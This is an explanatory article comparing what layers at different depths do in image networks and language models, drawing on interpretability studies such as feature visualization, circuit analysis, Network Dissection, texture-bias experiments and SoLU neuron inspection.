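# Layers in vision networks and language models: feature hierarchies, stages of processing and what depth means in each

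## What a layer does in an image network and in a language model

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of numerical steps called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, recombines the numbers using weights learned in training, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer's depth is its position in this series. Researchers often give it as a percentage of the total number of layers, so the sixth layer of twelve is at 50% depth.

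Researchers tend to find different things at different depths of these networks. Networks that recognise images are usually described as progressing from edges to textures to parts of objects to whole objects. In a newer and looser description of language models, the programs behind chatbots, early layers assemble fragments of text into words, middle layers work out more abstract properties, and late layers turn these into a prediction of the next fragment. The two descriptions sound alike, but whether "deeper" means the same thing in both depends on what a layer does in each kind of network, which differs more than the shared word "layer" suggests.

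### Image networks

The smallest working part is the neuron. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, define it as a weighted sum of inputs followed by a nonlinear function:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and F is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The result, h, is the neuron's activation.

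In a convolutional network (CNN), each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, typically 3×3 positions, and the network applies the same weights at every place in the image. Suppose the nine weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of uniform grey, the weighted sum is zero. If the left column is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the sum is 3, so the neuron responds to this vertical edge. If the colours are reversed, the sum is −3, and F sets the output to zero.

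Real networks contain filters much like this one. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a 2014 image classifier from Google. Edge filters in its first layer almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, according to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*. Each filter in a pair detects edges at positions the other misses. The next layer combines them into neurons that still respond when the edge shifts a little. This is about the simplest example of a layer building a new feature from simpler ones.

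A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "vertical edge here". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but some neurons respond to several different things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. So researchers also look for features in combinations of neurons, which they treat as directions in the space of all possible activations. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for instance, gives a direction that corresponds to black-and-white mosaics.

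Many CNNs insert a pooling step between convolutions. A common version keeps only the largest activation in each 2×2 block. This halves the grid's height and width, makes the exact position of an edge matter less, and means each neuron in later layers covers more of the original image.

How much more is a matter of arithmetic. The region of the input that can affect a given neuron is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

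r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁s₂ + …

In this formula, k is the width of each layer's window and s is its stride, the number of positions the window moves between one output and the next. Five 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1 each add 2 pixels, so a neuron in the fifth covers 1 + 5×2 = 11 pixels across. A layer's stride multiplies the contribution of every later layer. If a 2×2 pooling step with a stride of 2 follows each of the first four convolutions, the convolutions contribute 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 pixels and the pooling steps 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. With the starting pixel, the total is 78.

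| Convolution | Pixels across, no pooling | Pixels across, with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 5 | 8 |
| 3rd | 7 | 18 |
| 4th | 9 | 38 |
| 5th | 11 | 78 |

Full-sized networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues compute a width of 195 pixels for AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in CNNs, and 483 for ResNet-50, which normally takes images only 224 pixels wide. The whole image can therefore influence a neuron at the end of ResNet-50, but pixels near the centre of the neuron's receptive field have more influence because they have more paths to it.

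The standard account of image networks rests on this architecture. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* post (2017) describes GoogLeNet as starting with edges, then building textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns. The supporting pictures come from a procedure that starts with random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. A few years earlier, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had published influential pictures of CNN features made by a different method. The standard account contains two claims. The first is that features grow more complex with depth. The second, called feature hierarchy, is that each layer builds its features from the simpler ones before it. Pictures of what neurons respond to are good evidence for the first claim but only suggestive for the second, because they don't show the connections between neurons.

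Receptive field size also complicates the first claim. A neuron that covers 11 pixels cannot respond to a dog's head 100 pixels wide, whatever its weights, so part of the progression from small to large follows from the design and would hold for any CNN. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the textures in GoogLeNet's layers 3a and 3b are "still very local", and the first parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, appear in layer 4a, directly after a pooling step, so complexity and coverage jump at the same point. A neuron with wide coverage could still respond to a texture spread over a large area rather than to an object, so the account has empirical content, but less than the pictures alone might suggest.

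### Language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a whole sequence of text in parallel. The text is split into tokens. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and the model is trained to predict the next token. GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still use because its weights are public, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

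The model first looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write one layer's work as a sum, which in words is:

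new vector = old vector + contribution of attention + contribution of the MLP

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) then processes each token's vector separately. Some models run attention and the MLP at the same time instead of one after the other, but a transformer "layer" normally means the pair.

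A model may receive the word "Trending" as two tokens, "Trend" and "ing", and "ing" alone could end thousands of words. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of twelve language models, the first layer begins to resolve this ambiguity. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last token, and the MLP combines that signal with the information already there. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found an early MLP neuron that fires on the "ing" of "Trending", which is consistent with this mechanism.

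In the output step, which follows the last layer, the model rescales the final vector, multiplies it by a matrix that gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from the lookup to the output step, can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Everything a language model does beyond that comes from its layers.

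This design differs from a CNN in two ways. First, an attention head in the first layer can draw on any earlier token in the model's input, whereas a CNN has to stack layers to widen its view. This difference comes from the architecture, so it also appears among image networks. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far a ViT's heads reach and found that even the lowest layers contain both heads that focus on nearby patches and heads that span the image. Some systems use one stack of layers for both images and text. In the vision-language models that *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) examines, an encoder converts an image into visual tokens, which then pass through the same layers as the text.

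Second, a transformer layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. In a plain CNN, the fifth layer receives only the fourth layer's output. In a transformer, whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Residual CNNs such as ResNet-50 are also additive, which greatly affects what happens when a layer is removed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, ask whether the successive layers of a ResNet really change the representation or perform much the same operation many times, "refining the representation just a little more each time". The second possibility, known as iterative refinement, is an alternative to the feature hierarchy, and the same question arises for every transformer.

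The most explicit account of depth in language models comes from Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who propose four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build features that depend on context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to a business, without yet settling on a next token.
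3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many neurons jointly raise the probability of plausible next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the final layers suppress leftover features and unlikely candidates, and the prediction narrows.

Lad and colleagues present the four stages as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries are approximate and that a single layer may be involved in several stages. The number of stages is also unsettled. Lombardo and colleagues, who track where in the residual stream the predictive information lies, find three phases in the eight models they examined.

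### Where the two kinds of network end up

An image classifier and a language model end with almost the same operation. Both multiply a vector by a matrix and turn the resulting scores into probabilities, but they choose from different lists of possible answers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, chooses among categories such as "goldfish" or "school bus". These categories are abstract, so the network can discard information about the lighting, the background and the position of the fish before it reaches an answer.

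A language model must output literal tokens. If it is about to write "nappies", and its vocabulary splits the word into "n", "app" and "ies", then after the "n" it must output "app", a string that has nothing to do with babies. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found a late neuron that fires on "n" and raises the probability of "app". They call this process "re-tokenization" and see it as the counterpart of what the early layers do. If they are right, a language model's most abstract features lie somewhere in the middle layers, and the layers nearest the output deal with literal tokens again.

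This difference may have more to do with the task than with whether the network processes pictures or words. Some image networks, called autoencoders, compress a picture and then reconstruct it, so they too must get back to pixels. The familiar sequence from edges to objects describes networks trained to assign a picture to a category.

### Four senses of depth

"Deeper" can therefore refer to at least four different quantities, which the literature does not always keep apart.

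| Sense of depth | What it measures | In a CNN classifier | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | How far a feature is from raw pixels or tokens | Rises towards the output, on the standard account | Highest in the middle, on the four-stage account |
| Range of context | How much of the input can affect a neuron | Grows layer by layer, by fixed arithmetic | All earlier text, from the first layer on |
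| Sequential steps | How many operations have taken place one after another | Grows with every layer | Grows with every layer |
| Closeness to the output | How nearly the representation amounts to an answer | Rises towards the output | Rises towards the output, mostly in the later layers on the four-stage account |

In a CNN classifier all four tend to increase together, which is why a single word has worked so well there. In a transformer they can easily vary separately. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) examines the first of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers and finds hundreds of neurons that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. These neurons have a wide range and fairly abstract features despite being so close to the input. Several attention heads in that layer together produce something close to a weighted average of the nearby tokens. Such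 an average can be enough to identify, say, the language of a passage, so a feature that people consider high-level can take very little computation.

Conversely, a simple operation can need two layers. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later comes to "Marie" again. The obvious guess for the next token is "Curie". Elhage and colleagues traced such guesses to what they call induction heads, which they found only in models with at least two attention layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in the second layer looks for a token with that mark and copies it. The operation needs two layers because the second step uses the result of the first. It isn't abstract, and the whole text is already within range of the first layer.

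Counting layers from the input and measuring depth as a percentage can also give different answers. The twelfth layer is the last in GPT-2 Small but only an eighth of the way through GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Both models have applied the same number of layers by that point, but only GPT-2 Small uses the result directly to make its prediction.

### Three ways of testing a layer

Pictures and examples show what a neuron responds to. Three other methods recur in this literature, and each relates to a different meaning of depth.

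A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations, without changing the network, to find out whether some property can be read from them. Alain and Bengio, who introduced probes under that name, compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe measures how easily information can be read from a layer. No layer can add information about the image that was not in the pixels, so if a probe for "lion" does better at layer 40 than at layer 4, the layers in between have put the information into a more usable form.

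The logit lens, introduced in the blogger nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to show which token the model would predict at that point. It tests how close the residual stream at that layer is to the output. A layer that gives a meaningless result may still hold useful information in a form that the output step cannot decode.

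Layer deletion removes one layer and measures how much the output changes. In a transformer, the residual stream skips the deleted layer, so the next layer receives a vector of the right size that lacks only what the deleted layer would have added. If each layer built its features from those of the layer just before it, deleting one should seriously disrupt every later layer.

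## Inspecting features at each depth of image networks

The first-layer weights of a CNN apply directly to pixels, so researchers could always display them as small images. Most show striped edge filters or patches of contrasting colour. The weights of layer 4 apply to the outputs of layer 3, so displaying them as an image shows nothing recognisable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) got around this problem by running a network backwards, and their method did much to popularise the edge-to-object account.

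### Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer CNN, a close relative of AlexNet, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They then gave it a new photograph, picked a single activation in one layer, set all the others in that layer to zero, and sent the result back down towards the pixels. Each layer on the way down takes three operations:

1. Unpooling. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each block. Zeiler and Fergus recorded these positions on the way up, and on the way down they put each value back where it came from.
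2. Rectification. Negative values become zero, as they do on the way up.
3. Filtering. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each value back over the patch that produced it.

The result is an image of whatever in the photograph caused the chosen activation. Zeiler and Fergus took a random sample of filters in layers 2 to 5 and showed the images for each filter's nine strongest activations beside the patches of photograph that produced them. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more category-specific, responding to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

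The projections sometimes correct a wrong impression given by the photographs. For example, the nine patches for one layer 5 filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked that the pictures were not misleading. They slid a grey square across a photograph, and a filter's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the projection had highlighted. They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the network's activations changed. At layer 5, covering the left eye gave an inconsistency score of 0.069, compared with 0.107 for covering random regions. At layer 7, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.068 and 0.073. Layer 5 therefore seems to represent something like "dog's left eye" across different dogs, and the later layers seem to lose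 it, though five dogs is a small sample. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the later layers may be separating breeds.

One weakness of the method is that it uses pooling positions recorded from a single photograph, so the projection tends to resemble part of that photograph. If the projection shows a realistic dog's face, some of that realism comes from the photograph rather than the filter. The nine strongest activations are also a tiny fraction of a filter's responses, and the filter may respond moderately to many other things.

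### Reading composition from the weights

To find out how a network builds a feature, researchers have to look at the weights between neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. If researchers know what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can read from the weights how the network builds the later features from the earlier ones. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a group of features together with the weights that connect them.

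Their most careful example is a family of neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and cruder curve detectors from earlier in the network. The connection between a crude curve detector and a full one is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they reduce the later neuron's activation.

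A car detector in the later layer mixed4c works in a similar way. It has positive weights from window detectors near the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors near the bottom. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) lists car bodies as a third input. An example with invented weights shows how the neuron can depend on the arrangement of these parts. Suppose a window adds 2 in the top half and subtracts 1 in the bottom half, a wheel does the reverse, and the neuron's constant is −3. A car the right way up gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, and windows at the top without wheels give 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is zero in both cases.

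This is much better evidence of composition than a change in pictures from one layer to the next. If the pictures show windows in one layer and cars in the next, the car neuron may be combining input from the window neurons, or it may be adding up only shiny surfaces and shadows detected in the same layer as the windows. The pictures could be identical in both cases, but in the second case the weights from the window neurons to the car neuron would be close to zero.

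If an explanation in terms of weights is right, a researcher should be able to use it to predict what will happen when a weight changes, or even to build the feature from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their own account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. When tested on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the learned ones.

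Circuits can extend over several layers. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The pathways run through three layers, inhibiting each other, and then merge into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Some neurons along the way respond to a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, since the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

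There are good reasons to be cautious about generalising from these examples. *Zoom In* presents a few circuits from a network with thousands of neurons, and it describes a long tail of smaller weights that it leaves out of its main account. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* objects that explaining the car neuron by three inputs ignores every other input, and asks how much of the neuron's behaviour would remain without the others. It also points out that the wheel and window features need explaining too.

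We can't interpret a weight without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to, as Olah states in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. This is a serious difficulty when a neuron responds to unrelated things, as some do in the layer after mixed4c. That layer has no neuron comparable to mixed4c's car detector. The network instead spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Someone who inspected one neuron at a time would conclude that the network recognises cars well at one layer and worse at the next.

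The curve circuit is also less tidy than the feature hierarchy suggests. The same neurons build curves from lines, which is composition, and build better curves from cruder ones, which is closer to iterative refinement. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so its circuits are a poor guide to ResNets, which often work well with a layer removed.

*Curve Detectors* reports curve neurons in every vision model its authors had explored in detail. The evidence that higher-level circuits recur in other networks is much weaker. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for recurring features as anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of low-level features.

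### Counting concepts layer by layer

Someone had to choose each of those circuits. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoided the problem by scoring every neuron in a network's convolutional layers against the same list of 1,197 concepts. Their images come with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they find the places where its activation is in its top 0.5%, scale this map up to the size of the image, and compare it with the labelled region for each concept:

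score = area where the two overlap ÷ area that either one covers

A neuron counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, a low threshold. Suppose a neuron's active region covers 1,000 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 2,000, and the two overlap by 120. The score is 120 ÷ 2,880, or just under 0.042, so the neuron counts as a wheel detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

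They also asked people to judge the neurons of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break down the neurons that people found interpretable by type of concept:

| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
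| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable, of all neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

As expected, the share of interpretable neurons that detect colours falls from 63% in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, while the share that detect objects rises from 4% to 59%. The layers in between fit the expected progression from textures to parts to objects less well, because no layer has many parts and few objects. Parts first appear in conv3, where objects already outnumber them by eight to one, and textures are most numerous in conv4, after objects have appeared.

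Some of this may come from the measurement. The concept list has 584 objects and only 234 parts. The automatic labels are also less reliable in the lower layers. Raters accepted 71% of them in conv5, but only 54% in conv3 and 37% in conv1. One conv4 neuron was labeled "crosswalk" by the method and "horizontal lines" by people. In InceptionV1, the closest match for one early neuron is "cat", although the neuron seems to respond to whiskers that point left. A middle-layer neuron labeled with an object may well be responding to a pattern that often occurs on that object.

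Another possible reason is that this network recognises scenes, and a stove is part of a kitchen in much the way that a wheel is part of a car. What counts as a part depends on what the network is trained to classify. With AlexNet's window sizes and strides, a conv3 neuron covers a region of the image 99 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a whole object that is small or far away.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 neurons of conv5 with random mixtures of them, which carry exactly the same information, and the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. Individual neurons are therefore much more meaningful than arbitrary combinations, which supports counting them, but the count still misses any feature that the network spreads over several neurons.

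### How many neurons respond to parts?

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested the claim about parts more strictly. They used a dataset with the locations of 105 kinds of part, such as a cow's muzzle or a bicycle's wheel, to measure how well the filters of an AlexNet fine-tuned to detect objects could find each kind. They helped the filters considerably by cropping each photograph to the object, training an extra step to adjust a filter's window to the size and position of the part, and searching for the best combination of filters.

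Only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30%, on a measure that rewards finding the part and penalises false alarms. These were mostly large parts or parts that make the object easy to identify. The layer 5 filters scored 72% for a horse's torso and 7% for its ear. For 71 of the parts, some combination of filters found more than half of the instances, but many of these combinations also fired in many other places.

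Average performance over all parts did improve with depth, from 9.6% in layer 1 to 14.4%, 19.1%, 21.1% and 24.2% in layer 5. The climb was gradual, with no layer at which parts suddenly appeared. The help probably raises the early layers' scores, too. The best layer 1 filter scored 73% for the body of a bottle, although it covers only 11 pixels. In a photograph cropped to a bottle, a large box near the middle is usually a good guess for its body.

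The trend also depends on the task. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the average rose only slightly over the last three layers, from 17.5% to 18.1%.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also measured what proportion of filters respond to parts. An annotator looked at the ten strongest activations of each of the 256 filters in layer 5, for each of 16 kinds of object, and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing. On average, 7% of the filters responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. The annotators saw no consistent concept for 78% of the filters.

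This result seems to conflict with the 194 interpretable neurons out of 256 in the conv5 column above, probably mainly because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked about one kind of object at a time. A filter that responds only to cats' heads would count as a failure for cars, bottles and most other things, so the 78% is not the proportion of filters that are meaningless for every kind of object. The networks were also trained differently.

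The filters that respond to parts also matter more than their number suggests. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off filters one at a time, they found that only about nine of the 256 made a clear difference to the score for any given object. Of these, 40% responded to parts and 18% had no consistent concept that an annotator could name. Switching off all nine or so together lowered the average score by 48.6 points from 69.2, while switching off the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. They point out that the influence of part filters may explain why earlier researchers, who looked at a few strong responses, thought parts were widespread.

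### Texture bias and networks that cannot assemble parts

These results all leave open the possibility that a "dog detector" only detects fur. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. The two behave almost identically on ordinary photographs, because photographs that show dog fur usually show a dog.

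In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by making images in which the two disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the shape, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet mostly identified the texture. Among its answers that matched either one, the network chose the shape only about 22% of the time. This fits poorly with the standard account, in which late layers recognise objects by assembling parts in the right arrangement, because an intact outline should then count for more.

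In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, CNNs that cannot assemble large parts. They modified a ResNet-50 so that even its last neurons cover a patch at most 33 pixels wide. The network scores each patch for every category and averages the scores over the image, so shuffling the patches would not change its answer. With patches only 17 pixels wide, a BagNet still roughly matched AlexNet on ImageNet. Its pattern of errors also resembled those of ordinary networks such as VGG-16.

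BagNets do well on ImageNet without a hierarchy from parts to objects, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network has one. The circuits suggest that at least some features in ordinary CNNs work differently. In InceptionV1, the response of the head-and-neck neurons depends on which side the head is on, and the car neuron responds only when windows are above wheels. A BagNet cannot represent such arrangements if they are larger than its patch.

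The texture bias also turned out to be easy to change. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on them. The network then chose the shape about 81% of the time. In 2020 Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith got a majority of shape-based answers with much milder changes to the training images. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, and a tight crop often removes the outline and leaves the texture. Hermann and colleagues used less severe crops and added blur, noise and colour distortion. These changes had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture.

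The bias therefore comes mainly from the training images and how they are processed. Hermann and colleagues also found that a probe could often recover an object's shape from the hidden layers of a network whose answers followed texture. This largely reconciles the two sides, because the circuits concern which features a network contains, while the conflicting photographs test which ones determine its answer. A network can have good shape features in its middle layers and still rely mostly on textures such as fur.

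### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are a better test than CNNs of whether simple features come before complex ones, because CNN receptive fields grow with depth and partly impose that order. If simple features still come first in a network whose lowest layers include attention heads that span the whole image, the receptive field cannot be the whole reason.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled neurons in four ViTs with the same 12-layer architecture but different training. One learned from labelled photographs, one from captioned images, and two from images alone. For each neuron, the researchers collected the images that activated it most and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose the best description from 20,000 common English words. They kept the labels that scored above their layer's average, which left a little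 over 300 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

All four models showed the familiar order. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were mainly in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. Early layers were also repetitive. In the ViT trained on labelled photographs, for example, 19 first-layer neurons had the label "green". The early layers generally had fewer than 100 different concepts, and the late layers had about twice as many. A ResNet-50 showed broadly the same order, but its middle layers had more texture neurons, while the middle layers of the ViTs had more neurons for objects and natural things.

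This is good evidence that the general trend does not require a small receptive field. The study provides little evidence about composition, because its categories include colours, textures, objects, places and activities but not edges, curves or parts. It therefore could not have found the stages that researchers debate in CNNs. The labels also describe whole images, so a neuron that responds to one small detail may be labelled with whatever usually surrounds it.

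*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are especially common in vision transformers (ViTs), and sparse autoencoders help separate those responses. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer in three ViTs by hand, about 6,600 in all. Low-level features such as colours and lines were again most common in the early layers, and objects became more prominent later.

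Many of the early features were surprisingly local, depending on a single patch of the image. One detector of L-shaped corners failed whenever the corner crossed the boundary between two patches, although the ViT could have used attention to combine the patches. By layer 5 (counting from 0), one feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

A ViT also goes from local to broader features, and its design has some influence on this. It converts each patch to a vector separately before attention begins. A patch is a small window, typically 16 pixels wide, and the information inside it is the easiest to use.

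The same study also looked for composition by estimating how strongly each feature influenced those in the next layer and keeping only the most important connections. In one of the resulting circuits, which closely resembles InceptionV1's, colour contrasts feed a line detector, lines feed a curve detector, and lines and curves together feed a more complex curve detector. The two architectures have little in common, so this is probably the best evidence that building curves from lines is a general solution and not a quirk of CNNs.

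Another circuit responds to a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and become more specific to round fruit by layer 8. At layer 9 a feature for Granny Smiths combines the colour with the shape, and it persists to the final layer. Strongly connected features in neighbouring layers often point in nearly the same direction, which means that much of this process is the residual stream largely carrying features forward, not composing new ones. The features for green are carried through several layers before they are combined with shape.

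These connections are less direct evidence than the weights in InceptionV1, because they are estimates of influence averaged over all the patches, and they do not separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs. The researchers tested them in the ViT trained on labelled photographs by keeping the features in a circuit and setting the rest to typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, this preserved 94% of the model's preference for the right category, compared with 30% when they kept randomly chosen features.

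The model's feature for freight cars drew on wheels, containers and graffiti. The wheels and containers are largely what the standard account predicts for a late feature, but the graffiti was included only because it often appears on freight cars in the training photographs. Removing misleading features like the graffiti one, in seven categories, made the model better at distinguishing real examples from images that contained only the misleading cue, and overall accuracy fell by just 0.1 percentage points.

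Both the authors and 16 volunteers without experience in the field rated features in the middle layers as harder to interpret than early or late ones. Some of these features responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to geometric constructions such as vanishing points. The usual list of edges, textures, parts and objects doesn't include these, and a method that matches neurons to a fixed vocabulary is likely to miss or mislabel them.

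## Inspecting neurons and features at each depth of language models

To interpret a neuron in a language model, researchers collect passages of text on which it activates strongly, highlight the tokens responsible, and look for a common theme, because they cannot display the neuron as a small picture. For years this worked badly on transformers, because most MLP neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues changed the architecture to make neurons easier to interpret, then compared their findings at different depths with earlier findings in CNNs.

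### A model designed for inspection

Their change replaces the activation function, the F in a neuron's formula. Most such functions treat each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's values into shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest values. Each value is then multiplied by its share, so four neurons with values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 come out at about 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature that relies on a single neuron (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. During training, this favors giving each feature its own neuron.

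Elhage and colleagues trained models of 1 to 64 layers with and without the SoLU activation function. Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron, reading about 20 passages and deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% did, possibly because neurons in these models represent subtler things that take longer to recognise.

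The findings about depth come from a separate and much more informal exploration of the larger SoLU models. Many early neurons respond to one word in one setting. One responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none responds to the English verb. Others distinguish the "<" of Python code from the "<" of a web page. Elhage and colleagues compare these "token X in language Y" neurons to the families of rotated detectors in vision networks, with language in place of orientation. The comparison is limited because an early edge detector depends on only a few pixels, while a neuron for the German "die" needs some information about the surrounding text.

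Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract properties. One fires on numbers, whether written as digits or words, only when they count people. The model processes text from left to right, so the neuron's response to "twelve" in "twelve passengers" can depend on the earlier text but not on "passengers". Other middle-layer neurons are harder to classify, such as one that seems to help with the columns of plain-text tables.

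Late neurons often turn words back into tokens. A neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". The "nappies" neuron works the same way. Elhage and colleagues describe such neurons as extra entries in the output vocabulary that are available only after certain tokens. This interpretation depends partly on which layer the neurons are in. The "st" neuron could also implement a simple rule about which fragments follow each other, and it seems to spell out a word mainly because earlier layers could already have represented that word.

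Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons at different depths in language models play very different roles, as features in CNNs do, and hoped that a rough map of the layers would prove as useful for text as it had for images. They called their map very preliminary. It is based on selected examples and lacks a count of neuron types per layer like the one *Network Dissection* provides for image networks.

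Later experiments made the SoLU researchers doubt that a neuron's strongest activations are a good guide to what it does when it activates weakly. The architecture makes this problem worse. SoLU alone reduced performance, so they added a normalisation step after it, which scales small values back up. Features spread thinly over many neurons can therefore pass through the layer without appearing among the strong activations that people inspect.

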